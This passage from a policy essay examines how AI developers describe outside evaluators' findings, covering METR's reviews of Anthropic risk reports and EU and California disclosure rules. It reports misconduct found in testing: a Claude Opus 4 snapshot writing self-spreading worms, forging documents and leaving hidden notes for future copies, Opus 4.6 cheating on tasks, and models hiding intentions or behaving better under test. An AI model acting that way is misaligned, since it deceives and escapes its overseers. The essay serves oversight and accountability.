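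An advertiser may paraphrase an endorsement but may not present it out of context or reword it so as to "distort in any way" the endorser's opinion. In the FTC's example, a film critic's newspaper review is not an endorsement, but an excerpt becomes one when the film's producer puts it in an advertisement. If the excerpt doesn't fairly reflect the review, the advertisement is deceptive. A developer that quotes a sentence from an evaluator's report in a launch announcement is doing something similar.

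When the endorser is an expert or a celebrity, the advertiser also needs good reason to believe that the endorser still holds the views in the advertisement. The advertiser can meet this duty by checking at reasonable intervals, which depend partly on whether the product has changed. Of the three rules, this one is closest to the problem behind the Eleos correction, in which a summary no longer matched the evaluator's latest report. It would also suit models that developers keep updating, because an evaluator may have a different opinion of a later version.

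The guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and carry no penalty of their own. To act against a company, the FTC has to show that the company's conduct was deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act. It can then order the company to stop, and the company can face civil penalties if it breaches the order. A company can also face penalties for knowingly doing something the FTC found deceptive in an earlier case. In 2021 the FTC sent hundreds of companies a notice listing such practices, among them using an endorsement without good reason to believe the endorser still agrees with it.

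It is unclear whether any of this applies to system cards, because the guides contain no example about AI safety documents and the argument has to rely on analogy. A developer could argue that a 245-page card full of unflattering results is a technical disclosure, not a promotional message. The FTC could reply that the developer publishes it alongside a product and that customers use it to decide whether to trust the model. A short launch announcement is easier to classify as marketing. The guides would more naturally apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss announcement, which mentioned the outside experts between its test results and its decision to release, than to the model card. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the passage was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

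### Delay

Developers may object that they can't delay a launch while an evaluator reviews a paragraph's wording. Evaluators often finish shortly before release, and a company with competitors will not want to wait a week for a reply.

The Mythos Preview case suggests that the delay can be short. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it was safe to use internally. The card came out 42 days later. Sending Eleos a few paragraphs during that period would have added little to the schedule, especially as Eleos had tested intermediate versions of the model. But Anthropic was not preparing a general release, and a developer racing to sell a product might have less time.

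A deadline would deal with most of the remaining risk. The developer could give Calder two working days to reply and agree with it in advance that silence doesn't count as approval. If Calder missed the deadline, the developer would publish on schedule and add that Calder had not reviewed the passage, so readers would know how much weight to give the summary. Calder could still send corrections for a revised card.

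This review should also be practical, since evaluators already wait for developers to review their reports. METR's full report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval and still came out on the same day as the system card. METR would need much less time to check a single paragraph than OpenAI needed to review the full report.

### Refusal as a veto

More seriously, an evaluator could use its approval as a veto. It might refuse to approve the summary unless the developer softened a conclusion, postponed a release or removed an embarrassing fact about the evaluation. Evaluators can be wrong, and they have their own reputations to protect.

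Credit ratings show what can happen when publication depends on an expert's consent. Until July 2010, an exemption in Rule 436 let companies include credit ratings in their registration statements without the rating agencies' consent. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption, which meant that agencies could be sued under section 11 if they consented. They refused to consent. This was a serious problem for companies selling securities backed by loans, because SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose any rating the sale depended on. Within days, SEC staff told Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, that they would not recommend action against it for leaving the ratings out. The staff later extended this relief indefinitely.

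Congress had wanted to make the agencies more accountable, but the immediate effect was to leave investors with less information in the prospectus. The agencies refused because they feared lawsuits. An AI evaluator checking a paragraph in a system card would not face liability under section 11, but a small nonprofit might still refuse if it thought approval was likely to bring it blame for a later accident. A rule that prohibited any mention of an evaluation without the evaluator's approval could therefore leave readers knowing less.

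The developer can avoid this by giving the evaluator a say only in how its own work is described. Calder could object to the sentence about its 40 problems, but it could not stop the release or rewrite the developer's conclusion. If they still disagreed about the sentence, the developer could publish its own version, state that Calder disputed it and link to Calder's report. Calder would still have some influence, because the developer would rather avoid such a notice.

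The developer can also pressure an evaluator to sign off. Suppose the developer has the right to review Calder's report before publication, and Calder is considering the developer's summary at the same time. The developer might hint that it will approve the report sooner if Calder accepts the summary, which would give Calder a reason to sign something it thinks is misleading. Calder's contract could rule this out by setting separate deadlines for the two reviews and forbidding either side to make one approval conditional on the other.

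### A sign-off limited to accuracy

Sign-off could also make implied endorsement worse. A journalist in a hurry may read "Calder Bio approved this summary" as "Calder Bio approved this model". A developer might even like sign-off for this reason, since it could add the evaluator's approval to a document that previously had only the evaluator's name.

The solution is to limit the sign-off to accuracy and to say so where it appears. A poor version and a better one might read as follows:

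> Calder Bio has reviewed and approved this section.

> Calder Bio compared the two paragraphs above with its report of May 4 and told us that they describe its test and results accurately. It did not review our conclusion on biological risk or our decision to release the model.

In the first version, "this section" could include the developer's conclusion, and "approved" could mean almost anything. In the second, the developer identifies the paragraphs, the version of the report and the question that Calder answered. "Compared" and "accurately" describe a check of one text against another, which Calder can do without having an opinion on the release. The final sentence keeps readers from assuming that Calder would have objected to the conclusion if it disagreed.

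That sentence has to be true. Calder needs to see the surrounding conclusion to judge whether its work appears in a misleading context, so "did not review" might be false if Calder has fully approved the summary. The developer could instead write, less elegantly but accurately, that Calder "read our conclusion for context, and we did not ask whether it agreed".

A summary can also be inaccurate because of what it omits. If the developer printed Calder's score without Calder's warning about the small number of problems, the paragraph would misrepresent the report even if every word were correct. The evaluator should therefore be free to say that a summary would be accurate only with a particular caveat. Otherwise, by approving the numbers, the evaluator would help to hide the doubts about them.

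Some readers will still mistake the sign-off for an endorsement. The dental advertisement experiment suggests that people will sometimes misread even a clear qualification, and readers of system cards may do the same. The accuracy statement is better than a blanket disclaimer in one respect, because it tells readers what the evaluator did and doesn't rely entirely on the word "not".

Even when readers understand that Calder signed off only on the summary's accuracy, they won't know whether Calder disagrees with the release if the developer never asks for Calder's opinion, or asks and doesn't print the answer.

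## Publishing disagreement beside the developer's conclusion

A developer can ask an evaluator whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion and publish the answer, even if it is no. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of the model. Anthropic has also had METR review its risk reports, and METR has published the reviews in full. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time but disputed much of the reasoning. A summary that mentioned only the agreement would leave out those objections.

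### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. In most of Apollo's scenarios, the model had instructions to achieve some goal at all costs.

According to the system card, Apollo found more strategic deception in this snapshot than in any leading model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised against deploying the snapshot publicly or within the company.

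Anthropic replied in the same part of the card. It accepted that the snapshot behaved badly, because its own tests had found similar problems. It blamed much of the behaviour on the snapshot obeying harmful instructions too readily, a fault it already knew about and said it had largely corrected in later versions. It also considered some of Apollo's scenarios contrived, and concluded that Apollo's concerns did not apply to the model it was releasing.

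Anthropic may well be right that the final model was better, but the evidence for this came from Anthropic, and the card contains no Apollo assessment of the released version. Apollo's advice was about a snapshot that customers never used, so it is misleading to say that Anthropic released a model Apollo had told it not to release. It is also misleading to say that Anthropic satisfied Apollo's concerns, because Apollo would have had to test the final model to confirm that.

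Even with that gap, readers of the card learn what an outside evaluator thought about deployment, which system cards rarely include. But once a developer has printed adverse advice, readers who see none in a later card's account of Apollo's tests may conclude that Apollo had no objection. That inference is safe only if the developer has promised to print adverse advice whenever it receives any.

### METR's three reviews

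In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic chose how to present Apollo's advice and had the last word on it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are separate documents in METR's own words.

The first two reviews are about sabotage, by which Anthropic means a model acting on its own, against its makers' intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might quietly weaken research on AI safety or copy itself out of the company's control. The third is about the risk that a model could automate scientific research, including research that leads to dangerous technology.

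METR picks out Anthropic's main claims and rates each one on whether Anthropic has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. To decide whether it agrees, METR can use evidence from any source, so it can reject Anthropic's argument and still agree with the claim.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | Does METR agree? | METR's main dispute with the reasoning |
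|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Yes | Anthropic may be overconfident that it would notice a model hiding bad intentions |
| Report on Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Yes | The tests of the model's conduct may have missed problems, and there is little evidence about the limits of its abilities |
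| Section on automated research (May 2026) | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Yes, because of evidence from outside the report | Anthropic's evidence, mainly a survey of 16 employees, does not establish the conclusion |

"METR agreed that the risk is low" is true of all three reviews, but METR's opinion of Anthropic's argument got much worse between the first and the last.

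In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the evidence rigorous enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR pointed out that hiding a bad intention might be a simple task. A model could learn during training not to mention the intention in its chain of thought, and Anthropic's evidence about complex tasks would not rule this out. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still thought significant sabotage was unlikely because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

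METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. Its responses to two of Anthropic's claims show how a true statement of agreement can mislead. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model, but marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

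An assessment that found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals is much less reassuring if the model could have fooled it. Anthropic could accurately report "METR agrees that we found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals", but most readers would take this to mean that METR considered the model free of them.

METR had two reasons for its doubt. Models can often tell that a test scenario is artificial, and may behave better in a test than they otherwise would. METR also knew of misconduct that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. For instance, while measuring the models' time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of this was severe, but it suggested to METR that more misconduct could have gone undetected.

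METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without this evidence. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it first published the report, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the February argument was good enough at the time.

### Right answer, inadequate evidence

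The gap between conclusion and argument was widest in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's argument had three parts, which METR rated separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain |
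| The risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research in any field is very low | Agree |

METR accepted the starting point and the conclusion but was unsure about the step between them. A model that falls short of full automation could still greatly speed up AI progress. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose the direction of research. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed a model would automate AI research first. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

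In a post accompanying the review, METR (2026) writes that on Anthropic's evidence alone it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It agreed only because its own evaluations, and months of public use, had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in a key field. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" leaves all of this out. Anthropic could write a fair summary that is not much longer:

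> METR agrees that the risk is very low but does not think our report establishes this. Based on our evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

A statement that METR found no critical issues would be true of all three reviews, but it could also mislead readers. METR calls an issue critical only if it is severe enough to affect the report's main conclusion. Evidence from outside the report can therefore reduce a critical gap to a "significant" one, even if the report itself is no better. METR says this is roughly what happened in May. Without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

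### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate its research. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic and METR described the result differently, and METR's account changed as it learned more.

| Document | Account of the result |
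|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card | Three people at first thought it likely, and two thought it already possible |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | 0 of 16 believed it |
| METR's review of that report (March) | All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |
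| METR's review of the section on automated research (May) | After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50%, and one never directly answered the question |

Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but METR did not think this justified writing "none". METR had also reported in March that all five people changed their answers, but learned later that one had not. A reviewer that hasn't seen the underlying responses can repeat a developer's mistake.

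The missing answer was one of the smaller problems with the survey. The most sceptical option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Even 16 valid "Unlikely" answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

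The survey's wording and procedure may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title and introduction mentioned the safety threshold it would help to rule in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

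METR could criticise the survey only because Anthropic gave it the questions and told it about the missing answer. METR also found that other private evidence from Anthropic, such as examples of the model's mistakes, pointed towards lower risk. But readers who saw only Anthropic's sentence about the survey would have thought that 16 people had considered a clear question and all said no.

### Two versions of the same report

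A review applies to a particular version of a report, and developers revise their reports, often because of the review. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, and METR officially began reviewing it the next day. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on March 3. METR then wrote a second review and published both reviews together on March 12.

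| | Review of the February 11 version | Review of the March 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Claim that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | "Mostly agree", with a significant issue in the reasoning | "Agree", with no significant issue |
| Claim that the model could not hide such goals | "Uncertain" | "Uncertain" |
| Overall conclusion | "Agree" | "Agree" |

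METR objected that Anthropic's February report based its argument about training mainly on one stage, although dangerous goals could also arise at others. METR dropped the objection only after Anthropic revised the report. If METR had published only its March review, readers could easily have paired it with the February report and concluded that METR had accepted the original argument.

The opposite mistake would be unfair to METR. Someone who read the revised report alongside METR's February review might look for a passage METR had criticised, fail to find it, and conclude that METR had misread the report. METR guards against both mistakes by putting the version date on the first page of each review and listing the issues it removed.

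METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the February version, because that review covers the report as METR originally received it. It gave the same advice in May about its two reviews of the section on automated research. The original versions are a better guide to the quality of Anthropic's reports that nobody outside the company reviews, because they show what Anthropic considered good enough before an outsider intervened.

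METR hadn't yet adopted this practice for the pilot and published only a review of the final text. An earlier version of that review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Readers can see the totals but not most of the earlier criticisms. The published review counts the pilot's three significant issues after Anthropic's revisions, while METR's February review of the Opus 4.6 report counts eight before revisions, so comparing the two could make it seem that Anthropic's arguments had become far worse. Before revisions, the pilot had six significant issues and the Opus 4.6 report had eight. Afterwards, they had three and six. The reports also made different claims, so these totals are at best a rough guide to quality.

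METR describes one important change during the pilot. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The argument in the finished report looks more careful, but readers learn only from METR's appendix that a reviewer's question led to the change.

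In its updated May review, METR assumed that Anthropic would acknowledge the missing survey answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. It therefore reported no issues with how Anthropic had presented the evidence, whereas its original review had reported a significant one. The more favourable review applied to a version of the document that would not exist until Anthropic made those changes. METR promised a further review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion.

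METR's agreement in May that the risk was very low also applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR states that neither the report nor its review covers Mythos Preview.

A developer that cites a review should therefore give the date of the reviewed text, say which models it covers, and keep it available. The Eleos correction involved a similar but smaller mismatch.

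### Redactions and what never reached the page

Anthropic removes some passages from its public risk reports. Readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic (2025) says it redacted text from the pilot report if the text could increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. It asked METR, which had the unredacted report, to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

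METR addresses redactions under four criteria. It describes their general nature and extent, and says whether it accepts the developer's stated reasons for them. It judges whether they strike a reasonable balance between the developer's interests and the public's. It also says whether any of the hidden text is material to its disagreements with the developer. This last criterion is the most useful for detecting a hidden dispute, because readers learn from it whether METR's objections depend on text they can't see.

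For the pilot, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about differences between models, and Anthropic added a partial description. METR considered these redactions the only ones material to its assessment.

The public report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public safety redaction, and that one of the other four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR accepted all five redactions, although it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm. A reader who trusts METR can be fairly confident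 that the redacted passages do not contain a serious objection.

In these comments, METR judges only what Anthropic cut from the report, not what Anthropic never included. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately. Some answers led METR to drop or downgrade an issue, but METR did not consider whether each answer should have been public. The section on automated research had no redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the full survey. A report can therefore have no redactions and still leave readers unable to check its main evidence.

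METR also had to submit its reviews to Anthropic before publishing them. METR reports that Anthropic changed nothing in the pilot review or the May reviews. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. But for the 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR disclosed this and said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

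The veto is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement to Reuters that October that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published. The terms may have changed by then, or Anthropic may have been describing how it used its power rather than what its agreements allowed. Anthropic let METR speak publicly about the Opus 4.6 and automated-research reviews while they were in progress, so METR could at least have disclosed that a review existed if Anthropic had blocked its publication.

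### Reviewing an argument and assessing a risk

Even a reviewer with full freedom to publish usually answers a question the developer chose. In the sabotage reviews, METR considered whether Anthropic's evidence supported low risk along the pathways Anthropic had listed. Anthropic set the structure of the argument, though METR suggested additions. For example, METR wanted the argument about Opus 4.6 to include the explicit assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards.

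After the pilot, METR wrote that outsiders should also make their own assessments, which might consider different threats and use different methods. It added that its procedures would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. For example, METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its questions, but managed to interview only one. Although it noticed no substantial inconsistencies, a single interview is a weak check on those answers.

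In an independent assessment, the outsider starts from the risk and decides which evidence would answer the question. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR was reporting its own conclusions, so there was no developer's conclusion for it to appear to endorse. It still had to tell readers about redactions, and it stated in one sentence at the top that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

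A developer can misuse a review by presenting it as agreement with the developer's whole argument, or an independent assessment by quoting one favourable finding. The second misuse is easier to detect because readers can compare the quotation with the full assessment, which doesn't follow the developer's reasoning.

Publishing both sides' accounts at once also helps. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI released its report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their findings the same day. Journalists could compare the accounts from the start, whereas the public had waited 79 days for METR's statement on gpt-oss and 30 days for its first review of the Opus 4.6 report. Same-day publication does not remove the developer's influence, since OpenAI had commented on the outside investigators' draft before publication.

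### When Anthropic's policy requires outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the company's rules for risk reports. In the introduction, Anthropic writes that it will "aim to" have credible, independent outsiders review these reports, which does not commit it to having every report reviewed.

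Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for models that reach its threshold for automated research. For these models, it plans to publish risk reports subject to review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, or it expected such a doubling, and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase.

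Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and in May METR found Anthropic's published evidence on this kind of question inadequate. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that its models were still below the threshold, this commitment would not yet apply, and there might be no outside reviewer able to catch the mistake.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an external review of a risk report whether or not the threshold is met. It has had this power since version 3.2 took effect on April 29, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, which makes it harder for the company to choose someone lenient.

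According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust did not use this power for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The blogger welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed but thought the Trust should request a review next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* lists an external review first among what would settle the questions the report raised.

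Anthropic does not appear to have broken its policy. According to The Next Web, the company reported that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which would leave its models below the threshold on that measure. The August report includes a review of the document by Claude, and thezvi notes that the review raises a concern about the evidence. But Claude is Anthropic's own product, so its criticism can't replace a disinterested outsider's.

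The earlier risk report, from February, had only partial outside review. METR reviewed the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons, and said so in a footnote. Saying that "METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report" would therefore suggest that METR had an opinion on weapons risks it never examined.

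## What laws and reporting standards require

By December 2026, the European Union and California both had rules in force on what developers must disclose about outside testing. How far such rules limit implied endorsement depends on whether developers must disclose that outsiders took part, supply or publish the evaluators' own report, and summarise the work accurately, and on whether evaluators may object to the summary. The European rules entitle officials to see evaluators' own reports, and California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither set of rules gives evaluators the right to check what a developer writes about their work.

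### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

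Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires.

The developer must use outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must explain its choice of evaluator or justify having none. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had, or arrange for them to give the AI Office this information themselves.

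In its Model Report, the developer must also tell the AI Office "whether and how" outside evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead. OpenAI's gpt-oss announcement left this unclear.

The Code's rule on evaluators' own reports is the most useful of the four. A developer must include any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties and the evaluators' control over publication allow. Inclusion is "without implicit endorsement by the Signatories of the content of such reports".

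The drafters therefore recognised implied endorsement, but in the rules on Model Reports they protected only the developer from it. A developer that attaches a critical report from Calder Bio, the invented laboratory with the 40 virology problems, doesn't accept Calder's criticism by doing so. The rules contain no matching sentence for Calder, which has tested the model but may not accept the developer's conclusion.

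The duty also applies only if the outside experts wrote a report. If they gave only scores and comments, as OpenAI's biology panel did for GPT-5, the AI Office, like the public, will have only the developer's account.

A developer acting in good faith may send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must contain the developer's case for the model's safety and its account of how evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not include the evaluators' reports. Officials may therefore have the developer's description of Calder's influence, but not Calder's report, for about three weeks after a launch.

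The Code's main safeguard for accuracy is that officials get enough material to judge for themselves. The developer must supply all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also date and number each update and explain what changed and why, which would make a correction like the one to Anthropic's passages on Eleos easy to trace. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But the rules on Model Reports don't require the developer to show evaluators the passages about their work.

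An evaluator's best way to object is to publish. In a measure on monitoring models after release, developers promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided that the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the developer's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the developer may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

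This would be a large improvement on OpenAI's published Supplier terms, which set no deadline for approving text. But the measure covers testing after release, and it is unclear whether it would override a contract an evaluator signed before a launch. Thirty business days is six weeks, about half as long as the public waited for METR's statement on gpt-oss. Most press coverage of a launch still appears well before then.

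### What officials see and what the public sees

Suppose a developer attaches Calder's report to its Model Report, as the Code requires, and an official in Brussels reads Calder's warning that 40 problems are too few. The developer's public system card gives only the score, followed by the developer's own conclusion that the risk is low. People who read only the card still assume that Calder has no doubts.

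Under the Code, signatories publish a summarised Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The developer writes this public version, which must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level.

If the official at the AI Office asked why the misleading passage in the public card left out Calder's warning, the developer might well add it. But the official would first have to compare the two documents and decide that the difference was worth pursuing, and the Code doesn't require either.

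A confidential report is still useful because the AI Office, unlike readers of a system card, can demand more information or restrict a model. An evaluator may also write more frankly for officials than for the press. But a confidential report doesn't help the evaluator's public reputation, which depends on what the system card says.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California relies more on public disclosure. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train the most powerful models and have over $500 million in annual revenue.

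Such a company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report includes summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that a developer can meet these duties in a system card.

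California requires developers to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators or publish their reports. The required disclosure is itself a summary by the developer. A sentence such as "two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks" might satisfy the duty to state the extent of their involvement without telling readers what those organisations thought.

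The law's more important provision for evaluators bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans such statements by a large developer about its compliance with its own published safety framework. Because misleading statements are banned too, a developer can't defend itself merely by showing that each sentence was true.

If the developer in the Calder example knew of Calder's warning and printed only the score beside its own reassuring conclusion, the state could argue that the passage misled readers about the strength of the evidence. The developer could reply that the risk itself is a separate matter from who agrees with a conclusion. It could also rely on an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

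The state's case would be much stronger if Calder had objected in writing before the launch, because the developer could hardly claim a misunderstanding. If Calder had never given an opinion, the state would have to prove that the order of two accurate sentences was materially misleading. Much implied endorsement is of this second kind, so the ban probably covers the worst cases but misses many ordinary ones.

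The ban is also limited to the subject of catastrophic risk. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The ban would almost certainly not cover a misleading summary of Eleos's work on model welfare.

SB 53 gives an evaluator no right to see the summary or reply to it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, so Calder could complain to the attorney general but could not bring its own case. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of the developer who work on safety, not outside organisations.

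California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This covers models like the internal ones at OpenAI on which Transluce is not allowed to publish results. The AI Office receives the evaluator's report if there is one, but California receives the developer's summary, so its officials, much like the public, rely on the developer's account of an outside evaluation.

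### Audits and the other states

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include it.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes a California policy report that called for independent verification partly to "ensure that evidence is accurately represented". The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, so it had reason to stress the law's weaknesses.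 But its point is sound for implied endorsement, because the attorney general will rarely learn that a summary was misleading unless someone who saw the original evaluation can say so.

Audits wouldn't necessarily prevent implied endorsement. An auditor could find that a developer had run every test it promised and still have no view on whether its card described Calder fairly. The developer could then summarise the audit too, implying the auditor's endorsement as well as Calder's. To prevent this, an audit law would need to make the auditor check how the developer describes other outsiders' work, and let the public read the auditor's own findings.

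The audit duties in Illinois's SB 315 should be judged on those two points. New York's RAISE Act, another state law on the most capable models, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The older American rules on securities filings and advertising are stricter in places. For example, SEC Rule 436 requires an expert's consent to a summary of their work, but neither SB 53 nor the European code's rules on Model Reports include this requirement.

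Some developers consult evaluators even though the law doesn't require it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which draws on a survey of AI companies, describes having the evaluator check the developer's summary for factual accuracy. OpenAI keeps the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind gives outsiders less influence over the final text. Outside testers choose their own methods and hand over their analyses and raw data, but the company's own experts then rate how harmful the model's outputs were and write the reports.

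### The industry's own account of third-party assessment

Voluntary standards could fill the gap, since they can go into detail that legislators avoid. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes what member companies do or have considered. It says that prescribed standards do not yet exist, and it does not set any.

The report divides outside assessments by purpose. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning. In "robustness" work, they test the model with different methods. In "supplementation", they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

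The first label, "confirmatory assessment", could mislead readers. The Forum defines it as an examination of whether the developer's conclusions are well supported, and such an assessment can find that they are not. Anthropic could accurately apply the label to METR's critical review of its section on automated research, but most people would then assume that METR had confirmed the section's argument.

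The Forum is clearer about faulty reasoning, and tells reviewers to look out for developers who select supportive data, dismiss contrary findings or treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A summary of an outside evaluation can have all of these faults, but the Forum applies the warning to the developer's safety argument and has no rule on summaries, sign-off or dissent. It says protocols for sharing findings still need work.

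### STREAM and the duty to report disagreement

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets a much more exact standard for one part of a system card. It gives 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. Staff of METR and SecureBio, two organisations whose work developers often summarise, helped write the standard, and the group consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere.

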